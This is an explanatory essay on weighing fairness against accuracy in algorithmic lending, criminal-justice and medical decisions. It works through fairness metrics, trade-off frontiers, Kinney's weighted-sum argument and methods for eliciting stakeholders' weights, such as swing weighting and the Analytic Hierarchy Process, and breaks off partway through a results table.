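# Who should set the weights between fairness and accuracy in algorithmic decisions?

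## What does it mean to weigh fairness against accuracy?

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a place on a treatment programme, bail or a benefit. The algorithm uses what the organisation knows about a person to estimate something still unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and turns the estimate into a decision or a recommendation. Some of the estimates are wrong, and the refusals and mistakes often affect one group of people more than another. The organisation that builds or uses the algorithm, its operator, can often narrow that difference by adjusting the model. The adjustment may make the predictions less accurate, and the operator cannot determine from data alone how much accuracy is worth losing.

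Someone therefore has to choose the weights, and by default it is the operator. Researchers have tried giving part of the choice to other stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in how the algorithm decides, and especially to the people affected, such as loan applicants. This requires finding out which trade-offs each person would accept and combining their answers into one decision. Weights chosen by a few insiders may also reproduce the priorities of those already in charge, and so may weights chosen through consultation.

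### Accuracy and two measures of fairness

Accuracy is how well an algorithm's predictions match actual outcomes. The simplest measure is the share of cases it gets right. A loan model that correctly sorts 820 of 1,000 past borrowers into repayers and defaulters is 82% accurate. Other measures may suit an operator better. A bank, for example, can lose more from one default than from turning away one good customer. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) therefore uses the decision-maker's overall benefit where most studies use accuracy.

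A fairness metric measures how differently an algorithm treats groups. Two matter most here, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) explain both with loans in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. The approval gap compares the share of each group that gets a loan. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 48% of the other, the gap is 12 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. The error-rate gap compares the lender's mistakes in each group. It looks at the share of applicants the lender refused among those who would have repaid, and the share it approved among those who would have defaulted. When both shares are equal across groups, the algorithm satisfies equalized odds.

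Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect predictor would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 80% of the first and 60% of the second, and the lender could close that gap only by making mistakes. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains that when repayment rates differ, groups can have both equal approval rates and equal error rates only if the algorithm approves future repayers and future defaulters at the same rate, which would make it useless to a lender.

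A fairness metric can also improve for a bad reason. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard fairness correction to loan records from Lending Club, an American online lender. Before the correction, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. The model reached this ratio by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted, so the poorest borrowers were no better off.

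### A lender with three models

An invented case shows what a weight does. A lender has three models to choose from. Model A is 82% accurate and leaves an approval gap of 12 points, model B is 80% accurate with a gap of 6, and model C is 76% accurate with a gap of 2. Let *w* be the number of points of accuracy that a person would give up to narrow the gap by one point, and give each model a score:

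score = accuracy − *w* × approval gap

| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 12 | **79.6** | 76 | 58 |
| B | 80 | 6 | 78.8 | **77** | 68 |
| C | 76 | 2 | 75.6 | 75 | **72** |

Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 2 points and narrows the gap by 6, a loss of one third of a point of accuracy for each point of gap removed. Moving from B to C lowers accuracy by 4 points and narrows the gap by 4, a loss of one point for each point removed. So A scores best when *w* is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 1, and C when it is above 1, which means that setting *w* determines which of the three models is chosen.

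A team that optimises accuracy alone has set *w* to zero, and it gets model A even if no one on the team thought about the gap.

A weight is meaningful only relative to the units used to measure fairness and accuracy. If the lender reported the gap as a ratio, or counted profit instead of correct predictions, the same person with the same attitudes would need a different *w*. Measuring fairness by the error-rate gap instead of the approval gap could also change how the models rank. But people don't have to agree on an exact weight to agree on a model. For example, someone with a *w* of 0.4 and someone with a *w* of 0.9 both want B. Whether a simple sum is the right way to combine the two goals is a separate question.

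### The frontier, and when the two goals conflict

Suppose an engineer offers the lender a fourth model that is 79% accurate with a gap of 9 points. Nobody who cares about either goal should choose it, because B is both more accurate and fairer. None of A, B and C is both less accurate and less fair than another, so together they make up the lender's frontier. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines the frontier as the set of models that nobody can improve on one count without worsening the other.

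Once someone has chosen the measures, the frontier is arguably a fact about the situation. Wilms and Heitz prove, for yes-or-no decisions and a wide range of fairness metrics, that its position depends on the population, the value of the decisions to each side and the fairness metric, but not on the engineering method. Their result covers all possible decision rules, including those that treat groups differently, so a real lender with limited data and legal constraints may fall well short of the frontier. Fallah and colleagues study the problem of limited data. An operator has to estimate the frontier from a finite sample, and the resulting errors can affect the two groups unequally.

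Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when the frontier forces a real conflict between fairness and accuracy. They describe each algorithm by its average error for a Red group and for a Blue group. An algorithm is more accurate if it lowers both errors and fairer if it narrows the difference between them, so they measure fairness by the gap in errors, not the gap in approvals. They assume very little about what people want, only that everyone prefers one pair of errors to another if it is at least as good on all three counts (Red's error, Blue's error and the gap) and strictly better on at least one. Everyone therefore prefers errors of 10% and 20% to errors of 12% and 25%. But the assumption doesn't rank 10% and 20% against 21% and 22%, because the second pair is worse for both groups but shrinks the gap from ten points to one.

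This minimal standard is compatible with quite different outlooks. A utilitarian minimises total error, a follower of John Rawls minimises the error of whichever group fares worse, and an egalitarian minimises the gap. The frontier is every achievable pair of error rates that no other achievable pair beats by this standard. Liang and colleagues also show that the whole frontier can be found with a scoring rule much like the lender's, which puts one weight on Red's error, one on Blue's and one on the gap, by varying the three weights and finding the best choices each time.

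The frontier's shape depends on a property of the input data that Liang and colleagues call group-balance. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both algorithms, which can happen when, say, a hospital holds more precise records on its richer patients. With balanced inputs, the only tradeoff on the frontier is between one group's accuracy and the other's. A proposal that raises both groups' errors to shrink the gap is then a mistake, however much one cares about fairness, because some other algorithm does better. With skewed inputs, the frontier has an extra stretch along which the gap narrows only as both errors rise. Fairness and accuracy conflict there, and reasonable people can disagree. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money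 in which 31% of subjects accepted worse results for everyone for the sake of equality.

They found both patterns in hospital data. In records on 48,784 patients, the task was to predict who would have the greatest health needs. The algorithm best for White patients had error rates of 1.8% for White patients and 4.9% for Black patients. The algorithm best for Black patients still had error rates of 1.9% for White patients and 4.2% for Black patients. This is a clear skew, and most of the frontier consisted of the painful kind of trade. In 101,766 records on diabetes care, the task was to predict readmission, and the groups were women and men. All four corresponding error rates were about 39%, so there was almost nothing to trade.

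If an algorithm is allowed to use group membership directly, the worse-off group gets its lowest achievable error at every point on the frontier, and the gap can be narrowed only by making more errors about the better-off group. American law bars lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or sex, so this version of the frontier is mostly unavailable to them.

### Accurate about what?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to taking the accuracy figure at face value, as the discussion so far has done. They point out that accuracy usually means "label alignment," the share of cases in which the model agrees with the label in the records. These labels can be systematically wrong. American lenders long denied loans to qualified Black applicants, and a model trained on records of that practice will score well on accuracy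 by repeating it.

Errors in the lender's records could reverse the accuracy ranking of two of its three models, A and C. Suppose that 6 in every 100 records wrongly mark a good borrower as a bad one, and that A agrees with all six false labels while C disagrees with all six. Measured against the records, A is 82% accurate and C is 76%. Measured against the truth, A is 76% accurate and C is 82%. C is then more accurate than A as well as fairer, and it scored lower against the records only because it did not reproduce their errors.

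Cooper and Abrams conclude more broadly that framing the matter as a trade-off is itself a value-laden choice. Drawing a curve that trades fairness against accuracy rules out from the start the possibility that the two support each other. The framing also puts the burden of proof on those who favor fairness, because researchers write about the "cost of fairness" and hardly ever about the "cost of accuracy", although the same curve could be described either way.

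A mortgage study by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai retell, provides real numbers for the objection. They trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019 and then constrained it to approve Black and other applicants at similar rates. The approval gap fell from 17.4 points to 1.5, and overall accuracy fell by about 3 points. That is a loss of roughly 0.19 points of accuracy for each point of the gap closed, low enough that anyone who would choose B or C for the invented lender should accept it. However, accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and almost 2 for everyone else. But the labels were past lenders' approvals and denials, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those lenders. If they had turned down creditworthy Black applicants, part of the loss for Black applicants is correction. We can't tell how large a part from the data,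 which record who got a mortgage but not who would have repaid one.

The objection seems to me-too easily stretched, all the same.

This objection is strongest where the label records somebody's past decision, such as a denial or an arrest. It is weaker where the label records an event, such as a missed payment, though even then a lender has payment records only for people it approved. And even if the measured loss of accuracy is unreliable, the true loss may not be zero.

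### How often the trade-off turns up

Measured trade-offs are common, and Cooper and Abrams themselves acknowledge that most researchers adopt the framing because they keep seeing the pattern in their results. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 17 methods of reducing bias on 8 standard prediction tasks. Predictive performance fell in 42% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on the measure. Fairness improved in only 46% of them. In 25%, both got worse, which is a move away from the frontier rather than a trade-off.

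The loss of accuracy from making a model fairer varies widely. Narla could compute it in five evaluations, where it ranged from about zero to 15.9 points. On one set of law-school records, three models all cut the gap in predicted success by 96% to 97%, but two of them lost around 15 points of accuracy and the third lost one. The correction also changed the kind of accuracy the models were optimised for, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fairness. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) reports almost no loss of accuracy in programmes that ration scarce help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety.

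This is partly because many different models can be about equally accurate while treating groups very differently, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) stresses to lenders. An operator that has not searched among them may be well short of its frontier, and may then be able to make its first gains in fairness without losing accuracy. If the invented lender found a model with 82% accuracy and a gap of 4 points, there would be no reason to choose A or B, and only someone with a *w* above 3 would still choose C. It makes sense to search before arguing about weights, although the search does not always end the argument. The online lender Upstart and the outside monitor of its model disagreed over how much accuracy it was reasonable to give up for a fairer alternative.

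### Three decisions in one phrase

The term "the trade-off" covers two decisions that different people could make. The first is what to measure: which outcome counts as the truth and which gap counts as unfair. Outsiders sometimes settle part of this. American employment guidelines, for instance, treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. The second decision is how much weight to give the chosen metric. The four-fifths rule does not determine how much accuracy an employer should give up to raise the ratio between those rates from 80% to 90%.

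Different parties can choose the metric and set the weight. A regulator could fix the metric and leave the weight to the lender, or a panel of applicants could set the weight on a metric that none of them would have picked. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, asks "Who gets to decide what fairness means?" and suggests that the views of the community most affected should perhaps count for more than those of the public at large. An operator that trains a model for accuracy on its own past records has also settled who decides, by making the decision itself.

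## Must fairness and accuracy be combined as a weighted sum?

The invented lender scored its models by subtracting a weighted approval gap from accuracy. It could instead have rejected any model whose gap exceeded a limit, or put fairness first and used accuracy only to break ties. These rules can pick different models from the same list, so the choice of rule partly determines the outcome before anyone sets a weight.

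Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for a weighted sum. Fairness and accuracy can each be measured in many ways. One catalogue he cites lists 18 fairness metrics, and there are infinitely many "strictly proper" scoring rules, which are accuracy measures that reward a forecaster most, on average, for stating honest probabilities. Someone who cares about several of these measures needs a way to combine them into one overall judgment. Kinney derives the weighted sum from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

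### From indifference to a sum

Harsanyi asked how an observer judging on behalf of a society should take account of its members' preferences. He assumed that the observer and the members all rank lotteries (options whose results depend on chance) by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is too. It follows that the observer's valuation is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

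Kinney puts measures where Harsanyi had people. For each measure *M* he imagines an agent who cares about that measure and nothing else, with a utility function *u*<sub>M</sub> that states how good each value of the measure is. The function always rises as the measure improves, but it need not rise steadily. An agent might care a great deal about cutting an approval gap from 12 points to 6 and very little about cutting it from 2 to 1. Kinney's condition D then links these agents to the overall verdict. For any two lotteries μ and ν over the values of the measures:

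if μ ~<sub>M</sub> ν for every measure *M*, then μ ~<sub>Overall</sub> ν

The sign ~ stands for indifference, which here means equal expected utility. In words, if two gambles look equally good to every single-measure agent, they must be equally good overall. The result is that the overall value has the form

overall value = α + *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>

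where α is a constant and each *w* is the weight on one measure's utility.

The lender's models show why. Model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 12 points, and model C is 76% accurate with a gap of 2. Suppose for simplicity that each point of accuracy or gap always matters as much as the next. A coin toss between A and C then has an expected accuracy of 79% and an expected gap of 7 points. The agent who considers only accuracy is indifferent between this coin toss and a model that has 79% accuracy and a 7-point gap for certain. The agent who considers only the gap is also indifferent, so by D the overall verdict must be too. The expected value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of A and C, so the value of the certain model must also be halfway between them. The same reasoning works for any pair of models and any odds, so the overall value must be a linear function of accuracy and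 gap, which is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Kinney's own proof follows a 1985 argument by Kim Border and is by contradiction. If the overall function were not a weighted sum, there would be two lotteries with the same expected utility on every measure but different expected utilities overall, which would violate D.

### What the theorem leaves open

D does not force the weights to be positive. Someone who valued accuracy and liked large approval gaps would satisfy it, since that person is indifferent whenever both single-measure agents are. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the general point that indifference alone yields weights that can have any sign. Positive weights need the further condition that an option is better overall if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the others. Few people would object to this condition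 here, and Kinney stipulates positive weights when he applies his result.

The theorem also gives no values for the weights. Kinney thinks people should choose them, and the shapes of the utility functions, through "a deliberative process, both within and between agents". In his view, only the additive form is beyond dispute once they accept D.

Each of these weights depends on the scale of the utility it multiplies, just as the lender's *w* depends on units. Mongin and Pivato make this point about Harsanyi's theorem. They also recount the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem's utilities describe how someone chooses between gambles, and a person's attitude to risk need not match how strongly they care about a result. An analyst who wants Kinney's guarantee therefore has to use a formula for the utility of an approval gap that fits how the person would choose between uncertain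 gaps, not just a convenient one.

Once someone has fixed the utilities, the weights stay the same in every situation. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies Harsanyi's theorem to the goals of AI systems, calls such weights context-free. A person who thinks fairness matters more when a gap is already wide therefore has to express that through the curve of the fairness utility.

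### Objections to condition D

The most serious challenge Kinney considers comes from *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012). In its central case, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them, and she must give both the same medicine. On a scale where 1 is perfect sight, the first medicine leaves each child at 0.8. The second leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the worse off. Each child's expected utility is 0.825 under the second medicine, so it is the better bet for both. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off, and if she knew which child that would be, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because she already knows what she would do with full information.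 On their view, judging options by each person's prospects beforehand gives the wrong answer in this case.

In Kinney's version of the worry, each agent cares about a single measure. Two lotteries might look equally good to every agent even though only one risks a very unfair result, and D would still require indifference between them. He concedes that the objection has force when the utilities describe the well-being of real people, since a gain to Adam does nothing for Bill. But his agents are imaginary, so nobody is wronged when the agent that cares only about the Brier score, a standard accuracy measure, loses out. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly say that their argument implies nothing about trade-offs in which only one person's interests are at stake.

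I would accept this reply for a single person weighing several concerns, with one reservation. Someone might prefer the certain model, with 79% accuracy and a 7-point gap, to both A and C because it is tolerable on both measures. However the coin landed, that person would wish they had the middle model. This is Teresa's reasoning, applied to measures instead of children. Curved utilities can explain part of this preference. If each extra point of gap is worse than the one before, the agent who watches the gap already ranks the coin toss below the middle model, and D no longer applies. D rules out a concern for how the measures combine only if that concern remains after the curved utilities are taken into account.

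Kinney also replies that he assumes separate utilities only to keep the exposition simple. He says the theorem still holds if the list includes functions of several measures at once, such as one that makes fairness count for more when accuracy is low. This keeps the weighted sum but removes much of the theorem's content. If the list can include any function of the measures, it can include the person's overall valuation, which is trivially a weighted sum of itself with a weight of one. So the theorem restricts people only to the extent that they first agree on a short list of separate concerns.

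Another way to try to avoid a weighted sum is to replace D with weak Pareto, which requires the overall verdict to prefer one lottery to another if every single-measure agent strictly prefers it. Kinney notes that John Weymark showed in 1993 that weak Pareto does not guarantee a weighted sum, and he replies that there are good reasons to keep D. He may have conceded more than he needed to. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove that weak Pareto does yield a weighted sum, with no negative weights and at least one positive, as long as there is some pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. Their counterexample depends on two agents with opposite preferences, who never agree, so weak Pareto never applies. Kinney's agents each prefer a higher value of their own measure, so they all prefer an algorithm that scores higher on everything. His set-up therefore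 appears to meet the requirement, in which case anyone who rejects D but accepts weak Pareto would still get a weighted sum.

That leaves expected utility as the assumption to reject. It applies to both the overall verdict and the separate agents, and a person who judges gambles another way need not arrive at a weighted sum. Small departures from D matter less, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the indifference condition holds only approximately, the overall utility is still approximately a weighted sum.

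### The COMPAS illustration

Kinney tests his formula on COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will re-offend. His data are 7,212 predictions from Broward County, Florida, where journalists led by Julia Angwin compiled scores and two-year outcomes for a 2016 audit. Kinney converts COMPAS's whole-number scores to probabilities by reading a score of 4 as a 40% chance of re-offending, and so on.

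He then computes two accuracy measures and one fairness metric, each with zero as its best value. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, is −0.459. The logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, is −0.740. A forecaster who gave every defendant a 50% chance would score −0.5 and −0.693, so on Kinney's conversion COMPAS does slightly better than that forecaster on the Brier score and slightly worse on the logarithmic score.

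The fairness metric is equal opportunity, at −0.145. Kinney describes it as a difference in "false negative" rates, nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for everyone else. He treats "will not re-offend" as the positive class, so his false negatives are people who did not re-offend but whom the algorithm treated as a risk. Most writing on COMPAS calls these false positives. His rates are the average predicted risk among people who did not re-offend, not the share of them whom COMPAS placed above some cut-off.

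To turn the measures into utilities, Kinney first divides 1 by the size of each number, so that values closer to zero earn more.

| Measure | Value for COMPAS | First utility | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | **6.90** | 1.93 |

With positive weights that sum to one, COMPAS gets its best overall value when nearly all the weight is on equal opportunity. This is odd for an algorithm notorious for its unfairness to Black defendants. Kinney writes that one could either accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or change the fairness utility so that it penalizes shortfalls more heavily. To do the latter, he replaces 6.90 with its natural logarithm, 1.93, and COMPAS then gets its best overall value when all the weight is on the Brier score.

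The reversal shows how much the utility functions matter, but I don't think it supports any conclusion about COMPAS. An equal-opportunity gap of 0.145 and a Brier score of −0.459 have no common unit, so whether one is worse than the other depends entirely on the formula that converts them. Dividing the fairness utility by ten would have produced the same reversal. In a real consultation, the people who choose the utility formulas could therefore decide the result while others debate the weights. Kinney warns that you can learn very little about a single algorithm from its overall value, which is meant for comparing several algorithms under fixed weights and utilities. The illustration instead changes the weights for one algorithm.

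### A model that no weight selects

A sum can also exclude reasonable options. Suppose the lender's model B had turned out worse, with 78% accuracy and a gap of 9 points instead of 80% and 6. It is still fairer than A and more accurate than C, so no model on the list beats it on both counts. Scoring the three as before gives:

| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 0.6 | Score at *w* = 2 |
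|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 12 | **79.6** | **74.8** | 58 |
| B, changed | 78 | 9 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 60 |
| C | 76 | 2 | 75.6 | **74.8** | **72** |

B beats A only if *w* is above 4/3 and beats C only if *w* is below 2/7, and no number satisfies both conditions. A wins at every weight below 0.6 and C wins at every weight above it, so someone who asks a panel for its preferred *w* and uses the answer in this score will never choose B.

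The example does not refute Kinney, whose theorem allows curved utilities. A person with a *w* of 0.5 who also deducts ten points for any gap above 10 and another ten for any accuracy below 77% would give A a score of 66, B 73.5 and C 65. Applying a constant weight to the raw measures fails here, and asking people only for a rate of exchange between points of accuracy and points of gap assumes such a weight.

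The lender could also deal with the problem by randomising. If it tossed a coin for each applicant to decide whether A or C judged the application, it could expect 79% accuracy and a gap of 7 points, which is better than B on both counts, provided the same group is behind under both models. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler version in which chance matters mostly for applicants near the cut-off. It shows that such rules can fill gaps that fixed cut-offs leave in the frontier, but only under certain conditions. For example, when the goal is to equalise outcomes between groups, randomising helps if the decision-maker gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one, but adds nothing if the gain and loss are about equal.

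The lender has to toss the coin separately for each applicant. A single toss that picked one model for everybody would produce a gap of either 12 or 2, never 7. Many applicants may dislike having chance decide their loan, and Gupta and colleagues say a lender would need to explain and justify using it. If the lender rules out randomising, B remains a real option.

### Limits and priorities instead of weights

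The lender can easily select B by setting a limit on unfairness, since B is the most accurate model with a gap of at most 10 points. B is also the fairest model that is at least 77% accurate, so a minimum accuracy would select it too. Limits are easy to state and check, and an outsider such as a regulator can impose one without knowing anything about the lender's models.

But a limit implies odd trade-offs. To move from A to B, the lender gives up 4 points of accuracy to close 3 points of gap, or 1.33 points of accuracy per point of gap. It then declines to move from B to C, where it would give up 2 points of accuracy to close 7 points of gap, or 0.29 per point. Accepting the worse trade and refusing the better one makes sense if something changes at 10 points, as it might if the law presumes discrimination above that level. Without such a reason, the lender is treating a gap of 10.1 points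 as intolerable and a gap of 9.9 as no concern.

Lexical priority is more extreme. It ranks models on one goal and uses the other only to break ties. If fairness comes first, the lender picks C, and would do so even if C were no better than guessing. The lender picks A if accuracy comes first, and the gap matters only between equally accurate models. No finite weight can express such a priority across all possible models, because the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second. Over a short list of models, though, a high enough weight gives the same choice. Exact ties in accuracy are rare, so an operator that puts accuracy first can reject a much fairer model over a tenth of a point of accuracy.

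A more serious problem is that strict limits can harm the people they are meant to protect when they apply to predictions or decisions whose effects nobody has examined. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, demonstrate this with diabetes screening, drawing on more technical work by Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and others. They trained risk models on survey data from 18,000 American adults and assumed, following earlier medical research, that screening benefits a typical patient whose risk is above 1.5%. Under that rule, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients should be screened.

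Screening 85% of every group would mean lowering the risk cut-off for White patients to about 1% and raising it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Some White patients would then take a test whose burdens outweigh its benefits for them, while Asian patients with a risk of 2% would go without one they need. Equalising the share of diabetics whom the screening misses would cause similar harm. That share starts at 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients, and making both 0.7% would require cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Hiding race from the model would also cause harm, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from.

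The example suits the argument unusually well because a patient's interest in a test depends almost entirely on the patient's own risk, there are enough tests for everybody, and the survey includes laboratory results. In lending, the records may reflect past discrimination, so a rule that treats people strictly according to estimated risk can repeat the errors in the estimate.

### Weighing outcomes instead of metrics

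Judging decisions by what happens to people, instead of by fairness metrics that can mislead as they do in the diabetes case, still requires weights. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face arrest. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people to court as possible produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710. The researchers say that no option on this frontier is the one correct choice.

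Gupta and colleagues build a general method on outcomes, with three parties: a decision-maker such as a bank, the people it decides about, and a social planner who judges how benefits fall across groups. The method uses the bank's benefit in place of accuracy. If a repaid loan earns a bank 1 and a default costs it 4, the bank should lend only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, although a 50% cut-off would produce more correct predictions. The planner's judgement replaces the fairness metric. The planner can still be an egalitarian or a Rawlsian, but judges benefits instead of errors. The parties see the available trade-offs before they choose among them, hence "first see, then design".

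On a standard set of German credit records, policies on the frontier for accuracy and equal opportunity often fell short of the frontier when the researchers measured benefits instead. How much the bank gave up for fairness also depended heavily on the planner's goal. With separate cut-offs for each group, a policy that served the Rawlsian goal could leave the bank with about 98% of its maximum benefit, while removing all inequality between groups left it with less than 75%. Someone who had insisted on zero inequality before seeing these figures might have regretted it, or might have thought the loss worthwhile.

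The method moves the disagreement to an earlier step, where somebody has to decide how much a loan is worth to an applicant and how much a default hurts. Gupta and colleagues set these numbers themselves in their experiments. They say that their values are not recommendations, that real ones may be contested, and that the people concerned should help set them.

The case for a weighted sum is also weaker when a planner compares outcomes for different groups. Kinney could set aside the story of Adam and Bill because his agents were imaginary, but these groups consist of real people, and on his own account the objection then has force. A Rawlsian planner puts all the weight on whichever group is behind, so the weights on the groups are not fixed. An applicant can have good reason to add up her own concerns about accuracy and fairness and still reject a rule that adds up some applicants' gains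 and other applicants' losses.

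## How can one person's weights be elicited?

A person is unlikely to know their own weights as numbers. An analyst can elicit them by asking the person questions or offering them choices, then calculating from the answers how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in fairness. In some methods, the person has to state numbers directly. In others, they choose between two models or judge whether two people deserve the same treatment, and the analyst works out the numbers.

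### Asking for the weights outright

The simplest method is direct weighting, which *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) describes as popular in decision-support software. The person gives the least important criterion a score of 1 and scores every other criterion by how many times more important it is. The analyst then divides each score by the total to get the weights. Someone who gives accuracy a 1 and fairness a 3 has weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.75 for fairness.

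Asking the applicant takes a minute, but the lender can't use her answer until it knows what she was comparing. Suppose she says that fairness and accuracy are equally important. She might mean that one point of accuracy is worth one point of approval gap, which makes *w* equal to 1 and leaves models B and C tied. Or she might mean that the full ranges across the lender's models matter equally. Accuracy runs from 76% to 82%, a range of 6 points, and the approval gap runs from 2 to 12 points, a range of 10. In that case, 6 points of accuracy are worth 10 points of gap, so *w* is 0.6 and B wins.

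Now the lender adds an old model with 76% accuracy and a gap of 32 points. Nobody would choose it, because C is just as accurate and far fairer. But the gaps now span 30 points, so "equally important" gives a *w* of 6/30, or 0.2, and A wins. Adding this useless option has changed the decision, although the applicant's attitude is the same.

Swing weighting avoids this by putting the ranges into the question. The analyst describes an imaginary model with the worst accuracy and the worst gap on the list, 76% and 12 points. The applicant says whether she would first raise the accuracy to 82% or reduce the gap to 2 points. Her choice gets a score of 100, and she scores the other improvement relative to it. Suppose she chooses the gap and gives the accuracy improvement 50. Each point of gap is then worth 100/10 = 10 and each point of accuracy is worth 50/6 = 8.3, so *w* is 10/8.3 = 1.2, which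 selects C.

Adding the old model to the list also changes the question. Cutting the gap from 32 to 2 is three times as large an improvement as cutting it from 12 to 2, so she should now rate the accuracy improvement lower against it. To keep the same *w* of 1.2, she would have to lower her 50 to about 17. Swing weighting makes clear what she is comparing, but it relies on her to make corrections like this one by intuition.

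Zhang and colleagues decided against direct weighting because a 2001 study by Paul Bottomley and John Doyle found that people who repeat the exercise do not reliably give the same weights. Zhang and colleagues mention SMARTER as one alternative, in which respondents only rank the criteria and a formula turns the ranking into weights. With three criteria, the weights are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, from first to last. Ranking is easy for respondents, but it cannot distinguish someone who barely prefers fairness to accuracy from someone who cares about little besides fairness.

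### Three ratings and a matrix

Zhang and colleagues use the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. The person compares the criteria two at a time, saying which matters more and by how much on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a lender with the 1,000 loan records in the German Credit data. In these records, the 190 people aged 25 or under were 21% less likely than the others to have a good credit rating. They trained a model to predict repayment and let the lender set one cut-off for younger applicants and another for older ones. Each pair of cut-offs produces a profit per applicant, an approval gap between the age groups, and a gap in error rates. A repaid loan earns $2,000 and a default costs $10,000, so the error-rate gap counts approving someone who defaults five times as heavily as refusing someone who would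 have repaid. The lender rules out any pair of cut-offs that breaks the four-fifths rule in either direction.

Three criteria make three pairs, so the policy maker gives three ratings. In the case that Zhang and colleagues call balanced, profit and the approval gap are equally important, and each is twice as important as the error-rate gap. The software arranges the ratings in a matrix, where each entry is the importance of the row divided by the importance of the column:

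| | Profit | Approval gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Approval gap | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Error-rate gap | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to one. An eigenvector is a set of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Here the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the first row's entries by these weights and adding the products gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. The second row also gives 1.2, and the third gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Each result is three times the corresponding weight.

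With three criteria, that multiple is 3 when the ratings agree with each other and higher when they conflict. If the policy maker rates profit nine times as important as the approval gap and twice as important as the error-rate gap, she should rate the error-rate gap 4.5 times as important as the approval gap. If she instead rates the approval gap twice as important as the error-rate gap, the multiple rises to 3.56. Saaty's inconsistency score is half the excess over 3, divided by the average of that figure for random ratings, about 0.58. Here it is about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues set the usual limit of 0.1, so she would have to revise her ratings.

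The limit allows more inconsistency than it seems to. In the balanced case, someone could rate the approval gap five times as important as the error-rate gap, even though her other two ratings imply it is only twice as important, and still pass with a score of 0.08. Her weights would move to about 0.37, 0.50 and 0.14. Someone who answers 1 to every question just to finish would also pass, with a perfect consistency score.

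Once it has the weights, the software searches for the best pair of cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues report four cases:

| Preference | Weights (profit, approval gap, error-rate gap) | Profit per applicant | Approval gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | $130 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Smallest approval gap | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Smallest error-rate gap | 0.09, 0.09, 0.82 | −$250 | −0.08 | 0 |
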